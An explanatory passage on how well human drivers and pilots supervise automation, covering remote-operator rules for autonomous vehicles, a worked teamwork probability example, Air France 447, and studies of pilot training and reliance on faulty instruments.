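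The rules for remote vehicle staff, such as California's licensing and training standards and Germany's engineering requirement, are newer and demand less. Neither a driving licence nor an engineering qualification tests whether someone can judge an unfamiliar scene from video in a few seconds, so companies have to cover that in their own training. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, expect that training programmes and certification may become essential, depending on the tasks companies give remote staff.

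### Can drivers and pilots be compared at all?

Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that pilots usually have more time than drivers, work in teams, and train and take tests throughout their careers. Employers also select pilots. If pilots supervise automation better than drivers, any of these differences could be the reason.

Teamwork alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a driver catches 70% of failures and a two-pilot crew catches 95%. Two drivers who watched independently, each with a 70% chance, would together catch

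1 − 0.3² = 91%

So the second person could account for 21 of the 25 percentage points, even if pilots were no better trained. But two people who trust the same automation tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. On Air France 447, two pilots were at the controls and the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three identified the stall.

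The objection is strong against comparisons of drivers' and pilots' performance, but weaker against experiments within one occupation. In the Dutch experiment, all 20 pilots had passed airline selection and flew alone, and the groups had similar experience, so differences between occupations can't explain why varied practice helped. Casner and colleagues' pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and also had no advice from a colleague, yet most followed a faulty altimeter. Selection and training alone evidently don't make people reliable supervisors. To work out how much each factor contributes, researchers would need to give ordinary drivers some of what pilots have, such as regular simulator sessions or a second person watching, and measure the effect of each change separately.
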